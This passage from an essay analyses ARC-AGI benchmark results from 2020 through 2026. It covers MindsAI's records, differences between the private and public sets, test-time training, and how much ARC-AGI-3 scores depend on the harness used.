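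The newer results do make another of their judgements outdated, that frozen language models struggle with the abstraction and reasoning ARC demands. This was reasonable for the models they had reviewed, such as GPT-4, but GPT-6 Astra represented the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. So an optimizer is one way to learn during a test, but a sufficiently strong model can also learn a great deal through memory alone.

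Whether memory is enough for continual learning is much less certain. The version 3 scores measure performance within each game, not whether an agent can still play the first game after hundreds of others. Freezing the weights prevents old skills from being overwritten, but the agent would still have to find the right note in a collection that keeps growing.

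## What ARC results show about progress toward general intelligence

Between 2020 and early 2024, the top score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to 33%, and Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that progress toward general intelligence had stalled. By December 2026, AI systems had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. MindsAI held the record for part of that time, but its scores are easy to misread because they come from several puzzle sets of differing difficulty.

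### MindsAI's record

| Date | Riddles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 33% |
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 54% |
| July 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 41% |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 55.5% |
| June 2025 (date of the paper) | ARC-AGI-1, private | 58% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 15.42% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 12.64% |

In June 2024, a week after ARC Prize opened, the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced that Ryan Greenblatt had scored 51% with GPT-4o, against a previous best of 34%. According to *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the two researchers had confused the public evaluation set with the private one. The 34% was MindsAI's score on the private set (most accounts give it as 33%). Machine Learning Street Talk pointed out that MindsAI had scored 54% on the public set, so Greenblatt's result was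 not a new record.

MindsAI may have done much worse on the private riddles because they are harder. ARC Prize (2024) mentions anecdotal evidence that the sets differ in difficulty for people. Training may also explain part of the gap, since Chollet and colleagues say MindsAI pretrained its 2024 network on the public evaluation riddles as well as synthetic ones. If the June version was also trained on those riddles, the 54% partly reflects memory. Either way, the private score is more trustworthy.

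That score rose quickly. In *Community Newsletter 3*, ARC Prize congratulated the team on being the first to pass 40%, and by the end of the contest in November the team had reached 55.5%, the highest score of the year. MindsAI won no prize because winners had to publish their code, and it chose not to. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. ARC Prize conceded that its incentives did not suit research startups and planned to redesign the leaderboards.

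The 58% in Cole and Osman's paper is consistent with the official 55.5%. The paper came out seven months after the contest closed, so the higher score most likely comes from a later run. The difference is also small enough to arise by chance. A system that can solve 55% of ARC puzzles would typically score within about five points of that on a new set of 100.

A bigger worry is that the private set had not changed since 2019. ARC Prize estimated that competitors had made about 10,000 submissions to it. Each submission returned a score, so teams could gradually tune their systems to the set's 100 tasks without seeing them. In 2020, teams had collectively solved 49 of those tasks, all by some form of brute-force program search. ARC Prize concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carried little information about general intelligence.

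In the same announcement, ARC Prize wrote that it believed "AGI progress is no longer stalled", partly because of the year's gains on that set. The two statements are in tension. If half the puzzles can be solved by brute force, neither the flat scores before 2024 nor the jump afterwards can be a very good measure of general intelligence. The jump is better evidence for the narrower claim that training during the test works on puzzles of this kind.

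Cole does not seem to have published any conclusion about what these scores mean for progress toward general intelligence, any forecast of when it will arrive, or any remark on AI risk.

### Practice riddles and the spirit of the measure

In June 2024, Cole, Osman and Hodel debated whether their method kept to the spirit of Chollet's measure. The objection is that the network gained its skill by practicing on a great many artificial puzzles.

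Such practice is easy to produce. Hodel wrote a program, Re-ARC, that can generate endless new instances of the 400 public training riddles, and Chollet and colleagues mention another collection of 400,000 ARC-like riddles. People don't need this practice, since the two who first tried the private riddles scored 97% and 98%.

The reply is that practice does not supply the answers, because each private riddle follows its own logic and a solver still has to work out a rule it hasn't met. Results from frozen networks are decent evidence for this. Chollet and colleagues wrote that in 2024 no system that answered directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%. Cole and Osman's own frozen network reached 18% with the help of voting, still far below what their system scored when it trained during the test. If the practice riddles had already covered the hidden rules, freezing the weights should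 have lowered the score much less.

So the objection is wrong if it means that MindsAI's network was recalling solutions, but it is a valid point about efficiency, since a person does better with far less practice.

The three also defended the method by arguing that it could be adapted to similar problems, a claim that ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 later tested.

### Harder grids

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version but has more complex puzzles. They are still manageable for people, because the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained testers had solved, out of at most ten who tried. MindsAI finished third in 2025 with 12.64%, behind NVARC with 24.03% and the ARChitects with 16.53%. This time the team made its code open and won a $5,000 prize.

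MindsAI's other reported score, 15.42%, comes from the ARC Prize 2025 leaderboard. During a contest, the leaderboard uses 120 semi-private tasks, which the organizers have not published but have shown to commercial models. The final ranking uses 120 different tasks. MindsAI's two scores differ by about three tasks, but Guillermo Barbadillo's team fell from 11.94% on the leaderboard to 6.53% in the final ranking, which is a good reason to distinguish between the two kinds of score.

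The method carried over to ARC-AGI-2 well enough to beat nearly all of 1,455 teams. But MindsAI scored 12.64% there, down from 55.5% on an easier set, so solving about half of the easier set had not put it halfway to human ability.

A score in this range is also weak evidence about which theory of learning is right. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. MindsAI faced different tasks in the final, so the two systems can't be ranked against each other. Still, AlexNot's result makes it hard to attribute MindsAI's 12.64% to something only a neural network can do.

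Commercial models were already ahead by then. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a riddle and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for about $30. NVARC's entry cost 20 cents a riddle.

ARC Prize also found a new way that practice can affect ARC scores. While it was testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize called this overfitting on knowledge, meaning that a model can do well on hidden tasks it hasn't seen if the public ones are similar enough. It could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

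*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in results released on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the score and describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Neither account mentions Cole or MindsAI, so there is no evidence that he took part, though with 8,466 teams across the two contests, he could have entered without placing.

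Chen's score is hard to attribute to computing power alone. In 2024, Chollet and colleagues estimated that a program search could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars. The 2026 contest ruled out such a search because entries ran offline on limited hardware. Frieder's entry ran on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. As in earlier contests, however, the limits did not cover training before the test.

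In January 2026, before anyone knew of the jump from 24% to 91%, *ARC Prize 2025* said that reaching the 85% target was mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency would take new science. On that reading, the teams that passed 85% did so using principles that were already known. This view is more convincing than it would have been if offered as an excuse after the result.

One smaller result may matter more for Chollet's measure. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which is higher than the previous year's winning score, though on different riddles. A model that small cannot contain much general knowledge, but Faisal does not say how many riddles it was trained on.

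### Games without instructions

Test-time fine-tuning was harder to adapt to ARC-AGI-3. The grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 come with solved examples to train on, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 do not. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs built Stochastic Goose, the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview entry that Cole advised on. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Smit recalls wanting to train during the test, as on ARC-AGI-2, but not seeing how. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the next level and never returned to a level it had passed, so it had little chance to practise.

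The solution was a network that learned, as it played, which actions changed the picture on the screen. The agent then searched only among those actions. Like Cole and Osman's method, it learned during the test, but it did not use the mock tests at the centre of their method.

Stochastic Goose won with 18 completed levels. Its developer acknowledges that it was an attempt to get the highest possible score in two weeks and did not form the kind of abstractions that interest Chollet. The organizers then closed the loophole with new games in which an on-screen timer moves even after a useless action, and wasted actions lower the score.

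The scoring rule partly reflects Chollet's definition. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline. According to the Tufa Labs team, an agent that needs two or three times as many actions scores close to zero. The rule therefore penalizes a system for needing more experience inside the game, but not for using what it learned earlier. The same team notes that even small language models already have the concept of a maze.

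Frontier models' best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

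The latest scores still depend heavily on whether the harness preserves a model's reasoning between moves, as the adapted ones do. Faisal gives these results:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the first column and 2.5 in the second. Much of the apparent difference in intelligence between the two models is therefore a difference in how well each performs without its earlier reasoning.

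The standard score is better for comparing models, because the harness is the same for every developer's model. The adapted score seems fairer for judging what a system can do, because human players are also allowed to remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's experiment with an earlier model had already shown that nothing in the adaptation is specific to these games.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check them against what has happened so far and use them to plan. With Claude models, it scored about 99% on the public games in July, when the official semi-private record was under 8%. Part of the gap arose because, when a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better result. Schema also supplies a strategy that suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well, so its designers deserve some of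 the credit for the score.

Tufa Labs won the contest, where entries have to run offline, with 72.56%. Its summer entry, The Duck, was already very different from Stochastic Goose. It used an open language model that wrote code as it played, and the team told ARC Prize that hand-built tools had made it worse. Frieder's agent, which trained no weights on the games, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Adaptation during the test is still essential on ARC-AGI-3, but it no longer has to take the form Cole and Osman gave it.

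### From a score to general intelligence

Chollet has never treated a pass on ARC as proof of general intelligence. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he wrote that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI (quoted by software developer Simon Willison). o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

Failing an ARC task is stronger evidence about general intelligence than passing one. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, one kind of task that is easy for people and hard for a machine is enough to show that the machine falls short. Success on the same task removes only that piece of evidence, because there are many other skills and the machine may have used a method that doesn't generalize. A member of the Tufa Labs team said, when asked, that a system could do really well on ARC-AGI-3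 and be no closer to AGI. Stochastic Goose had come close to being an example of this.

The 2026 scores shouldn't be dismissed on these grounds, however. A loophole like the one in the preview games doesn't help a system outside the benchmark, and the models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 have done remarkable things elsewhere. Faisal reports that the organizers pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They think such work uses the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Because proofs can be checked, these results don't establish the same ability in fields where success is harder to recognize. But they are good evidence that the scores reflect more than skill at small games.

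ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The test is meant to measure invention, which means coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. This may change the standard. By Chollet's criterion, as ARC Prize quoted it in 2025, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. If most people also struggle to invent what ARC-AGI-4 requires, a low score would not show that AI still falls short of that criterion.
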